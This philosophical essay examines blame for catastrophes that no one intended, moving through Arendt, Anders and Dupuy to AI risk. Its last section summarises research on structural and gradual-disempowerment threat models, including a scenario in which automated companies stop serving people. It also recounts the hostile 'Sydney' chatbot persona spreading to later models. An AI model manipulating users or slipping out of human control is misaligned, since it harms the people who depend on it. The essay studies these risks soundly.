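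Arendt called Eichmann's failing *thoughtlessness*, meaning that he never stopped to examine what he was doing and, above all, could not look at anything from another person's point of view. His clichés protected him from having to. She did not mean that he was stupid or careless in his work, which he did very thoroughly. She thought such thoughtlessness could do more damage than all the wicked instincts put together.

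Arendt used the word "banality" for Eichmann and his motives, not for the murders. In a 1963 letter to the scholar Gershom Scholem, she said she no longer believed in radical evil. Evil could be extreme, she wrote, but it had no depth, and it could lay waste the whole world because it spread over the surface like a fungus. Theologians had looked for the root of evil in pride or envy, but Arendt found no root in Eichmann.

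Many historians now doubt that Eichmann was as free of hatred as Arendt believed. Even if she was right, he lacked only a wicked *motive*, such as hatred or cruelty. He still *intended* the deaths, as a hired killer does even if he feels nothing about his victim. Arendt once wrote that he "never realized what he was doing", but he knew where the trains were going, and she describes his visits to places where the killing was under way. Unlike the woman who lights a bonfire without checking the wind, he had a job whose purpose was to deliver people to their deaths, and he worked hard to succeed at it.

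### Why Arendt thought Eichmann should hang

Some readers thought *Eichmann in Jerusalem* excused Eichmann, but Arendt approved of the death sentence and ended her epilogue with a speech she thought the judges should have made to him. She also rejected the argument that he was only a cog. A political scientist may describe a bureaucracy as a machine with human parts, she wrote, but a court has to ask what the person in front of it did. She compared a defendant who says that anyone else would have done the same in his place to a burglar who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit the average number of burglaries.

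In the speech Arendt wrote for the judges, they tell Eichmann that there is an abyss between what he actually did and what others might have done. They reject the excuse that he only obeyed. Small children obey, but an adult who carries out a policy supports it. In politics, she wrote, "obedience and support are the same". She also approved of the judges' own remark that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who uses the weapon with his own hands. The man at the desk is more to blame because he gives orders to many killers. Anders had said that distance dulls the conscience. The two points are compatible, because distance can make an act easier to commit and also increase the blame for it.

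Arendt noted that modern legal systems generally assume that a person commits a crime only if he means to do wrong, and Eichmann apparently thought he was doing his duty. Her own justification for his execution was that he had carried out a policy of not sharing the earth with the Jewish people and several other peoples, so no one could be expected to want to share the earth with him. This argument did not depend on whether he had felt wicked. Dupuy repeats her quotation from the lawyer Yosal Rogat, that a great crime offends nature so that the earth itself cries out for vengeance. He leaves out her preceding remark that modern people reject this idea as barbaric. She then admits that Eichmann's judges relied on it all the same, and that it was the best justification for his death.

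All this assumes that Eichmann could have done otherwise, and Arendt's evidence was that other people did. She describes Anton Schmidt, a German sergeant who helped Jewish partisans with forged papers and army trucks until the Germans caught and executed him in 1942. She concluded that most people will comply under terror but some will not. In her 1964 lecture "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", she said that those who refused to take part had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and had decided that they could not. She added that they were not especially clever or educated.

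### Action and rule by nobody

Arendt had already written about harm that nobody intends in *The Human Condition*, published in 1958, the year Anders went to Hiroshima. There she distinguishes making a thing from acting among other people. A carpenter knows what table he wants, can see when it is finished, and can break it up if he dislikes it. Someone who acts starts a process among people who will respond in their own ways, and others will respond to them. If a union calls a strike, the employer may give in, close the factory or call the police, and each response will have further consequences. The union can't know beforehand how the strike will end. If it goes badly, the union can call it off but can't undo what has already happened.

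Arendt wrote that anyone who acts becomes "guilty" of consequences he never intended or even foresaw. This closely resembles Anders's "guiltlessly guilty", but in her view it had been true of politics since the Greeks. She thought people could cope with it by making and keeping promises, which make the future a little more predictable, and by forgiving one another for what they had not known they were doing. She did not extend forgiveness to extreme crimes and evil that people commit willingly, and she did not forgive Eichmann in her later book.

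Arendt thought modern science had made the problem worse. Physicists had begun to set off natural processes that would never occur on earth without human beings, such as those that release nuclear energy. They had brought the uncertainty of human action into nature, which people used to regard as regular.

Anders worried that people can know how many an atomic bomb will kill and still be unable to take the number in. A bomb dropped on a city does more or less what its designers expect, so they can estimate the deaths in advance. In Arendt's account of action, however, people can't know the result beforehand, because it depends on what others will freely decide to do. Someone who orders an atomic attack therefore foresees the deaths, however little he feels them, while someone who starts a strike that ends in a riot may have had no way to foresee the riot.

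In *The Human Condition*, Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and added that it could be one of the cruellest kinds of rule. She explained why in *On Violence* (1970). People have traditionally called a government a tyranny when it doesn't have to answer for what it does, but under a tyrant they at least know whose government it is. In a large bureaucracy, one office makes a rule, another interprets it and a third applies it. A person who has suffered from the result can't find anyone to argue with, because the official at the counter didn't make the rule and whoever made it has never heard of the case.

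Arendt was talking here about what it is like to live under such a system, and who will answer a complaint. This doesn't contradict her refusal to excuse Eichmann for being part of a bureaucracy, because its officials still make decisions. A court can call one of them in and ask why he did what he did, as the judges in Jerusalem did with Eichmann. This works best when the official knew that he was helping to commit murder, and is much harder when each office did something that looked reasonable by itself.

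### Two views of blame

Anders describes a limit that everyone has, and he writes in the "Commandments" that neither the powerful nor anyone else can be held responsible for the gap itself. Arendt describes something Eichmann failed to do but a sergeant with far less power managed. She strongly disliked the suggestion that there is an Eichmann in each of us. Anders was much more willing to say something similar, and in 1964 he published *We Sons of Eichmann*, an open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus.

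Anders still thought that people could be to blame. They can't help having a small imagination, but once they know this, they can Take it into account. Those who know that their actions will affect distant generations, and carry on as if they didn't know, commit "criminal negligence", he says in the "Commandments". In a passage from his 1956 book that the editors of the theses reprint, he complains that the phrase "suicide of humanity" gives the people who really build and control the bombs an excellent alibi, because it blames all of humanity, most of whom never wanted or planned the bomb. He insists that there are actual culprits, and that anyone who now understands the danger and fails to warn others becomes one of them.

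This moves much of the blame to an earlier point. If nobody will be able to feel what a weapon does when it is used, people should question it while they are still building it. Anders's rule was to have and use only things whose built-in principles one could accept as one's own. A technician at a missile factory may be a kind man with a clear conscience, but Anders would tell him to examine the missile rather than his conscience. The advice is useful, but it doesn't settle how much the technician is to blame compared with his manager, or with a neighbour who pays taxes and never thinks about missiles. If almost everyone is negligent, calling them negligent does little to distinguish their degrees of blame.

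Arendt is more useful for judging particular people, because she asks what each of them did and whether others in the same position refused. Her account is weaker where there is nothing obvious to refuse. Schmidt could see the people his army was murdering, but a clerk who approves one of ten thousand harmless-looking permits might think hard about it, consider everyone's point of view, and still not discover that the permits together will poison a river. If he had no way of finding out, he was not thoughtless and is not to blame for the river, but he is to blame if the figures were in a report on his desk that he never opened.

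## Dupuy's argument that the line between natural and moral evil is gone

Dupuy draws a stronger conclusion from Anders and Arendt than either drew. Anders insisted that the bomb had culprits, and Arendt thought Eichmann should hang. But in his Tokyo lecture of 30 June 2011, Dupuy says that we cannot use our moral categories to describe or judge an evil too great to conceive. He speaks of a "new regime of evil", in which people can no longer distinguish natural from moral catastrophes.

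He never sets the argument out step by step. Its parts lie scattered through his 2005 article on Hurricane Katrina, the short book on tsunamis from the same year, and the lecture. In order, they come to roughly this:

1. In a culture steeped in Christianity, an evil counts as moral only if someone intended it.
2. All other suffering is natural evil, and nobody is to blame for it.
3. People can now make and destroy far more than they can imagine, so they can do immense harm without wickedness, or even while trying to do good.
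4. They can also start irreversible processes in nature, so that future storms and droughts will be results of human action that hardly anyone wanted.
5. The greatest evils therefore no longer depend on the intentions of the people who cause them.
6. People can't fit such evils into either category, so they describe crimes as natural disasters and blame natural disasters on human beings.
7. The line between natural and moral evil has therefore gone.

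Dupuy states most of these steps but leaves the second implicit, and his conclusion depends on it. If a harm that nobody intended can still be a moral evil because somebody was careless, then the line between natural and moral evil still exists, but in a different place from where he puts it.

Dupuy's starting point is doubtful even as a description of the Christian tradition. Under the law in the Book of Exodus, if an ox with a habit of goring kills someone, and its owner had been warned but failed to keep it in, both the ox and the owner are put to death. The owner is condemned even though he knew only of the danger and didn't want anyone to die.

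### Natural disasters blamed on people

Katrina is Dupuy's main example of people blaming a natural disaster on human beings. He also cites the tsunami of 2004, after which some people said that the wave would have lost much of its force if tourism, fish farming and building had not destroyed Thailand's coral reefs and coastal mangroves. Within months of Fukushima, he was hearing that Japan should never have built nuclear power stations on coasts exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis. In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles ?* he calls this way of thinking a confusion of categories.

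The confusion is hard to see, because someone who says that the wave was natural but that clearing the mangroves was reckless is still distinguishing natural from moral evil. She would be confusing them only if she also blamed someone for the undersea earthquake. In Tokyo, Dupuy himself grants that people had good reasons for what they said about the mangroves.

Dupuy also began from the ordinary distinction between natural and moral evil. Afanasov (2020), in *"Mourning for the Future", or the Cartography of Apocalypse*, a Russian review of the book, quotes Dupuy's account of being asked to comment on the 2004 tsunami. Dupuy at first cheerfully replied that he had nothing to say, because he worked on catastrophes for which human beings were directly or indirectly responsible.

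### Crimes described as natural disasters

Dupuy calls the opposite mistake the *naturalisation of evil*, which means speaking of a human crime as if it were a natural disaster. He thinks people do this when a crime is too great for them to bear. The book's English-language publisher, Michigan State University Press, calls the temptation "irresistible" in such cases. The temptation is easy to understand, because treating a massacre like a tsunami lets people avoid asking who ordered it.

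Dupuy's best evidence is what Anders heard from the survivors of Hiroshima. Dupuy also says that the Jews of Europe replaced the word "holocaust" with *Shoah*, which he takes to mean a natural catastrophe, in particular a tidal wave. This evidence is weaker because the Hebrew word can mean any sort of ruin or devastation, and in Isaiah it refers to what an invading army will bring. Daniel DeForest London, who reviewed the book in COV&R's *Bulletin 65* (2020), the newsletter of a society devoted to the ideas of the French thinker René Girard, gives a simpler reason for the change. "Holocaust" originally meant a burnt offering, so the word suggests that the murderers sacrificed six million people to God.

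Girard had linked all violence with the sacred, and Dupuy distinguishes victims of nature, victims of violence and sacrificial victims, whom he thinks people constantly confuse. Describing murder victims as a sacrifice implies that God wanted their deaths, and describing them as if a wave had carried them off implies that nobody did, so both descriptions leave out the killers.

In the 2005 article, Dupuy also compares the attacks of 11 September 2001 to an earthquake because, he writes, nobody had claimed them, they had no declared aim, and they struck regardless of who the victims were. But Osama bin Laden had claimed responsibility on video a year before the article appeared. Very few people can have mistaken the attacks for a natural disaster, since the United States began bombing Afghanistan within a month in pursuit of the culprits.

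The habit is probably older than the twentieth century. Guillin (2020), in *Penser dans la perspective du pire*, credits Dupuy as probably the first French-speaking philosopher to explore this field, but observes that immeasurable suffering has long led people to hold gods or nature responsible. If that is right, naturalisation is a recurring tendency, and Dupuy needs other evidence for a new regime of evil.

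### Fukushima and the intention to do good

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and disabled its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Dupuy told an audience in Tokyo that he had guessed the day after the tsunami that the Japanese would connect Fukushima with Hiroshima. The novelist Haruki Murakami soon did, calling Fukushima the country's second nuclear disaster. Dupuy admits that a Westerner finds the comparison scandalous at first. He compares a reactor, which holds back the chain reaction it starts, to a caged tiger, and notes that tigers sometimes escape.

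Much of Dupuy's reading of the 2011 tsunami in Japan is symbolic. Survivors of a crime had called it a tsunami, and he imagines nature speaking from the top of the real wave and punishing humanity for the comparison. He mentions that the Mariana Islands were among the first places to evacuate, and that the planes that bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had taken off from one of them, Tinian. He says "as if" each time, but the reading is still uncomfortably close to Malagrida's claim that the Lisbon earthquake was punishment for the city's sins, and the people who drowned in 2011 had no part in the bombings. The 2021 English version omits the passage.

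Dupuy's more serious comparison is between intentions. He says that the evil at Hiroshima came from an intention to do evil, and the evil at Fukushima from an intention to do good. The reactors were built to supply electricity, and many people in the West hoped that nuclear power would save them from both global warming and running out of fossil fuels.

Here Dupuy follows Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a critic of industrial society who thought the greatest threats now came less from the wicked than from "the industrialists of good". Dupuy's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose mission is to bring peace, health and prosperity to the world. Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* that Illich also influenced Dupuy's main book on catastrophe.

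Illich called this *counterproductivity*, which happens when an institution grows so large that it defeats its own purpose. One of his best-known examples was the car. In the 1970s he worked out that the typical American man spent about 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and covered 7,500 miles. His average speed was therefore less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

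Fukushima doesn't fit this idea very well. Illich's calculation holds even if no car crashes, because people lose the time in normal use. The disaster at Fukushima was an accident, and it came after the oldest reactor had run for about forty years. Good intentions ended badly in both cases, but in different ways, and the difference matters for blame. Almost everyone who drives adds a little to the traffic, but particular people decide how high to build a sea wall. If they knew that a bigger wave was possible and put off the work to save money, their wish to supply electricity doesn't excuse them.

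### Processes that nobody can call back

In the 2005 article, Dupuy gives a more general reason for thinking that harm no longer depends on intentions. He starts from Arendt's distinction between making a thing and acting among other people. Acting sets off a process with no natural end, and people have always had to live with results of their own actions that turned against them like foreign powers. Dupuy suggests that religion, tragedy and politics grew out of this experience as ways of limiting the danger.

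Until recently, Dupuy says, such processes ran only through human affairs, but people can now start them in nature. Tomorrow's weather will result from what people did, though nobody will have made it the way a carpenter makes a table. He therefore thinks modern technology is more like action than like making. It would be a "fatal presumption" to rely on technology alone to get people out of the trouble it got them into, because each remedy may start another such process.

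Australia's cane toads are a small example that makes the point plausible. In 1935 Australian scientists released the toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging the sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across much of the country and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. Nobody has found a way to get rid of the toads.

But a process can be irreversible and still be expected, and Dupuy writes as though irreversible processes were also unexpected. At Fukushima the chain reactions stopped when the earthquake struck, before the tsunami arrived. The fuel kept giving off heat from radioactive decay, which no operator can switch off, and it melted because the cooling systems failed. Engineers had known about this heat for decades and had built the cooling systems to remove it, so they could predict the process very well even though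 they couldn't stop it. Someone about to start a process he can't stop has more reason to think beforehand, so irreversibility tends to increase the blame.

Dupuy also gives two accounts of what people know. In the article, he says people will have started most of these processes without wanting to or knowing it. But in *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, he complains that people could not believe what they knew, even though scientists had made the dangers of global warming known for more than 25 years. He adds that our generation has more moral knowledge than earlier ones, which did not know what they were doing.

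Both accounts can be true, but of different people. A family that burned coal in 1850 had no way of knowing it would affect the climate. A government that approves a coal-fired power station today foresees the harm, or could foresee it from its own reports. People often fail to believe what they know, as smokers do about the risks of smoking, but this is different from ignorance.

### Why honest operators worry him more

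Dupuy assumes that the people who run the nuclear industry are competent and honest. When he said so in a 2006 book about Chernobyl, anti-nuclear activists in France sent him death threats. He says they misunderstood him, because this assumption makes the situation as grave as it can be.

He seems to reason that a country could remove the danger by replacing bad people with good ones if bad people had caused it, but that replacing people will change nothing if good people are the cause. Honest people are also hard to warn, since they cannot understand why anyone would attack them. Campaigners who portray the engineers as villains weaken their own case, presumably because anyone who has met the engineers can see that they are not.

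Dupuy has a good point about the cure. He is less convincing about the size of the danger, because a power station whose managers hide cracks from the inspectors is surely more likely to melt down than one whose managers report them. He also calls his assumption a bet, and making things look as grave as possible is no reason to think it true.

He sees a similar danger in nuclear deterrence. Under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, two enemies each keep the power to destroy the other. In Dupuy's account, a sort of third party that they have created together holds them back. This nuclear "tiger" has no malice but could tear both apart at any moment. He concludes that nobody can understand deterrence while believing that evil requires an intention to do evil.

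A nuclear war could start by accident. But people have aimed the missiles at cities and trained crews to fire them. Someone who plans to kill millions if the enemy attacks has a conditional intention to kill them, even if he hopes the enemy never attacks.

### Three claims in one

Dupuy treats three claims as interchangeable. He says that people cannot grasp harm on this scale, that such harm does not depend on what anyone intends, and that the difference between natural and moral catastrophes has disappeared.

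None of these follows from the others. People can fully intend a harm they fail to grasp, as when a general orders a hundred thousand deaths that he cannot picture. Harm can also be independent of anyone's intentions without erasing the line between natural and moral evil. Hardly any driver who kills a pedestrian meant to do it, yet people easily distinguish a drunk driver from one whose car was hit by a falling rock.

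It is also hard to say that the distinction has disappeared without using it. When Dupuy announces "the loss of differences", he calls Hiroshima a moral disaster, the tsunami a natural one and Fukushima an industrial and technological one, and readers can follow him only because they still distinguish natural disasters from moral ones.

Dupuy could reply that he is describing what has happened in people's imaginations. He says in the lecture that much of the drama of Fukushima takes place among symbols, and he traces Western dread of the accident to the Book of Revelation, in which, as he reads it, human chaos and the violence of nature become indistinguishable at the end of time. On this reading, the line between natural and moral evil still exists, but frightened people lose sight of it. This claim is much more believable, and historians and psychologists could test it. It would not excuse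 anyone, though, because people who commit a crime are still responsible for it when their victims call it a tsunami.

London, who reviewed the book for COV&R, takes Dupuy to be arguing roughly that talk of sacrifice and natural catastrophe shows how readily people avoid responsibility, and that they should stop doing so. London quotes his statement that it is time "to abandon the tsunami as a universal metaphor for catastrophe", but warns that readers may find it hard to tell whether Dupuy agrees with the philosophers he is summarising. Dupuy seems to have noticed the problem, since he interrupts himself to deny that he sides with Voltaire against Rousseau.

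Afanasov finds the book interesting but complains that its narrative is muddled, its conclusions are unclear and its biblical tone is not always convincing. In one unclear passage that Afanasov quotes, Dupuy writes of Eichmann that there is no "why", only causes as blind as those that make a wave carry off one life and spare another. This could be Dupuy's own view of Auschwitz or an example of the naturalisation he warns against.

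### Murderers without wickedness

Dupuy took the title of his lecture from Anders's phrase about a paradise of "murderers without wickedness". Yet in it he presents Hiroshima as the case in which evil came from an intention to do evil, which looks like the opposite description of the same bombing.

The best defence is to separate motives from intentions, as one can with Eichmann. The Americans who bombed Hiroshima could have intended to kill its inhabitants without being motivated by malice.

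This defence preserves the title, but Dupuy loses Hiroshima as one of his main examples. If people decided to kill the inhabitants and did so, the deaths depended on their intentions, and Hiroshima is a moral evil even by the strict standard that he attributes to Christian culture.

Dupuy argues in just this way in his book, where, Afanasov reports, he borrows a test from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose that in early 1945 the Allies had decided to force Germany to surrender by killing hundreds of thousands of civilians in two cities of the Ruhr. Dupuy asks how this would have differed morally from what the Nazis did in Czechoslovakia and Poland, and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The reader is supposed to find no difference. The argument is strong and old-fashioned, because it relies on the moral categories that in Tokyo he declared powerless.

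Defenders of the bombing reply that its purpose was to end the war and save lives. If they are right, good intentions lay behind Hiroshima as well as Fukushima, and Dupuy's contrast between the two fails. The two would still differ, because the planners of the bombing used the destruction of a city as a means, while nobody at Fukushima had any use for a meltdown. The old distinction between intending a harm and at most foreseeing it therefore still applies.

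### Intentions and habits of mind

Near the end of the lecture, Dupuy says that only the situation matters, not the intentions of those who govern us. He then says that holding a responsible position in nuclear power requires a frame of mind that puts ethical questions in a separate and secondary domain. In the French text, he calls this frame of mind the main source of the evil. The English version has "this situation" instead, which shifts the blame from the frame of mind to the circumstances.

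Dupuy can fairly answer that a habit of mind is not an intention, because what people aim at differs from what they bother to think about. An engineer may sincerely want to provide safe electricity and still leave any question about who might die to the public relations office. This is close to what Arendt called thoughtlessness.

But people can examine their habits of mind, and others can reproach them for not doing so. The engineer's fault is then a kind of negligence, which moral categories describe quite well. In the 2005 article Dupuy also calls pride the main threat to humanity's future. He recalls that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that physicists had "known sin", and explained years later that he had meant the sin of pride. Dupuy's warning against pride seems to assume that moral judgement still applies to what people do.

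Dupuy ends the lecture by comparing his emphasis on situations with an outlook described in a book by the Japanese scholar Hisayasu Nakagawa. The book discusses Masao Maruyama's thesis that Japanese culture gives situations a force that imposes itself on individual wills. Nakagawa's example is the emperor's declaration of war on the United States and Britain in December 1941. The emperor said that war had unfortunately broken out by a necessity that could not have been otherwise, and he asked, "Was it my will?" Dupuy suggests that the West may have rediscovered this outlook, for better or worse.

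Surely it is for the worse. Japanese commanders had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor for months, and the emperor had approved the decision to go to war. A head of state describing his own country's attack as something that happened to it is a strong example of why intentions still matter.

### A fate that people can avoid

Dupuy treats the naturalisation of evil as a temptation, but he also wants people to think of the coming catastrophe as their fate. His publisher calls this a "metaphysical ruse" for turning evil into a fate that people may choose to avoid. He seems to condemn people for describing Hiroshima as a tsunami and then recommend that they think about the future in the same way.

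A parable by Anders, which Dupuy retells at the start of the book, suggests a reply. Nobody believes Noah's warnings about the flood. One day he puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that many people have died, that they themselves are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false". Noah treats the flood as certain to get people to act. By contrast, someone who calls Hiroshima a tsunami is describing a crime that has already happened, and in effect protects the people who committed it.

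Dupuy has another reason for talking about fate. He worries that when people believe they are "the sole cause" of what will happen to them, they become more arrogant. If they think they must save the world by themselves, they may rush into disaster. He probably hopes that the thought of fate will make them humbler.

This is a reasonable defence, but not everyone will react as the carpenter did. According to Afanasov, Dupuy writes that everyone helps to keep up the rush towards the abyss while regarding it as an outside force that nobody can escape. He adds that our fate is already fixed and that we nevertheless create it. A minister who has just approved a coal mine might welcome the claim that our fate is fixed and forget that we create it. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, objects that if people can keep putting the catastrophe off, they will again picture a future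 in which it never comes, the comfortable belief Dupuy wanted to take from them.

### Castel and the return of the wicked

The French philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel rejects the idea that people let catastrophes happen because of blindness or a weak imagination. In *The Coming Evil*, he assumes for the sake of argument that humanity will certainly die out, and that the last human being is closer to us in time than Christopher Columbus is. He then asks how people who know this will behave.

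Castel answers that some of them will do evil on purpose and enjoy it. Immanuel Kant thought that no man would accept a night with the woman he desired if he knew he would hang for it in the morning. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan was less sure, because a man who could do anything he liked to her, even torture and kill her, might accept. Castel goes further, suggesting that the certainty of death could itself encourage such a man. People who believe that nothing will come after them may act in the same way. He mentions the Nazis, who knew the war was lost and still held up ammunition trains so that transports of Hungarian Jews could reach Auschwitz.

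Castel suspects that something like this has already begun. He has read about American drivers who fit their trucks with a device to produce more smoke. He also thinks the best-informed members of the elite tell "plain, conscious, and deliberate lies" about climate change rather than being in denial about it. In his view, writers such as Anders have wasted their effort explaining why people are insensitive. He calls some of the proposed remedies, including Dupuy's, remarkably astute, but says they all assume that people do not really believe in the final catastrophe.

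Gillouard thinks that Castel brings back the wicked person, whom Dupuy had lost, and so gives readers somebody to be angry with. Anders had described an "end of wickedness", and imagined the devil rubbing his hands because he no longer had to corrupt anyone. People now did his work without meaning any harm, or even while doing good. Gillouard objects that Dupuy's approach tends to treat everybody alike, although some people profit from the damage while others suffer from it.

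A few drivers with smoky trucks do not show that the powerful have chosen destruction, and Castel's claim about the elite is mostly suspicion. Gillouard also doubts that it is useful to tell people the end is certain, since those without power might give up or grab what they can before it comes.

Castel admits that people are caught up in the results of decisions "which nobody could, or can, see as perilous". He therefore does not think that wickedness explains everything, and Dupuy can accept that it explains some things. For example, a family that heats its house in a cold winter and an oil executive who reads his own scientists' forecasts and then pays someone to deny them both add to the same drought through global warming. Dupuy's account fits the family, while Castel's fits the executive because he knows what he is doing.

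## AI catastrophe as the product of a system with no one intending it

Some researchers fear that people could unintentionally ruin humanity's prospects with artificial intelligence. They imagine companies, governments and ordinary users making many separate decisions, most of them sensible, that together do irreversible damage, much as families warm the climate by heating their houses. The better-known stories of AI catastrophe instead have a culprit, either a person who uses AI as a weapon or a machine that turns against its makers.

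### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI risks into *misuse*, such as faking a video to disrupt an election, and *accidents*, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. The paper added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations among many actors rather than from a single accident or misuse.

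If a would-be bomber loses interest or an engineer takes more care, the danger from misuse or accident shrinks a good deal. A structural risk stays about the same when one person behaves better, because somebody else would have done much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope had become so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

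The outbreak of the First World War may be a historical example of a catastrophe that no one intended. European armies planned to move by rail, on timetables so tightly connected that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one well-known interpretation, this helped push governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as their engineers had intended.

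AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped states find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, a government that wanted only to defend itself might fear losing its weapons and fire them first. Nobody would have misused AI, no AI system would have failed, and the war might not involve AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply the idea to the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.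 That pressure explains why they took the risk, but the example doesn't fit the avalanche comparison very well, because the woman would probably have lived if those few engineers had left the brake on.

### Sorting AI risks by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways in which AI could harm a whole society by asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. They borrow their method from safety engineers, who list possible failures by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, so that every case ends up somewhere. In order, the questions run like this:

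1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is one of *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is *bigger than expected*. For example, a company generates hate speech to train its filters, and the text leaks.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, the harm is *worse than expected*. An email assistant might learn that people use its suggestions more when it makes them nervous, and slowly teach millions of people to distrust one another.
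4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If they expected the risk and went ahead without wanting the harm, Critch and Russell call it *wilful indifference*. A company might keep a profitable design even though its own staff worry that it hurts users.
5. Were the people who intended the harm acting for a state? If not, it is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, *state weaponisation*.

From the second onwards, the questions closely follow the ordinary distinctions between intending, foreseeing and neglecting harm. The people who build weapons intend the harm, and the indifferent company foresees it. The makers of the email assistant did neither, and whether they were negligent depends on what they should have checked. The questions concern only the makers, not whether a machine could itself be at fault.

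The order of the questions causes a problem, however, because once a case counts as diffusion of responsibility, nobody asks what the people involved expected. Ten companies that each foresaw a disaster and carried on would be put in the same category as ten that had no way of knowing.

Critch and Russell's real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People intervened, and prices recovered. Even in this case, someone had bad intentions. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. He can't have caused it alone, since his orders mattered only because many programs responded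 to them and to one another.

They also tell a story about a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the program too and investigate more of the unemployed. Each arrest raises the risk the program predicts next. An employer who prefers the applicant with the lower predicted risk is doing nothing unusual, but together the employers and the police help produce the crime they are trying to avoid.

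Their most ambitious story, the "Production Web", begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies let it do the managing. Goods become cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business because they can't match the prices. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing form a loop that needs nothing from people. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people. By the time everyone agrees that they aren't, people depend on these companies for food and other basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

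### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

An *existential* risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on the subject usually picture a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

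She relies on three ideas from the study of complex systems: small changes can have disproportionately large effects, trouble in one part can spread to others, and an effect can feed back into its own cause. Suppose convincing fake videos lead people to distrust the news. When the power fails, many of them ignore official instructions. Repairs then take longer, and people come out of the blackout trusting the authorities even less. A society might cope with either problem alone, but each makes the other harder to handle.

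Kasirzadeh calls her scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, propagandists use AI to write a different message for each voter. Criminals take over household devices, including refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories design deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people begin to censor themselves. People lose trust in the media and public institutions. By 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared.

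Then a coordinated cyberattack cuts off electricity to billions of people. AI had already made markets unstable, and now they collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to agree on what has happened or what to do. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to make more serious mistakes. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

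A surprising number of people in this scenario mean to do harm, including the propagandists, the hackers, whoever makes the germs and whoever plans the attack on the grid. But nobody need have intended the final collapse. Only the loss of jobs looks much like the family heating its house, where no one means any harm.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections also helped distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years.

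### Why a society that does not need people might stop serving them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a final shock and even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why these systems serve people, to the extent that they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. The other, which they think is easier to overlook, is that the systems need people to run. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for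 about 70 percent.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be little work left for people to move to. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems increasingly decide what the economy produces. In the harsher one, the machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

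Culture has also depended on people to hold beliefs and pass them on. A belief that destroyed its community usually disappeared with it, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because models could easily reproduce it.

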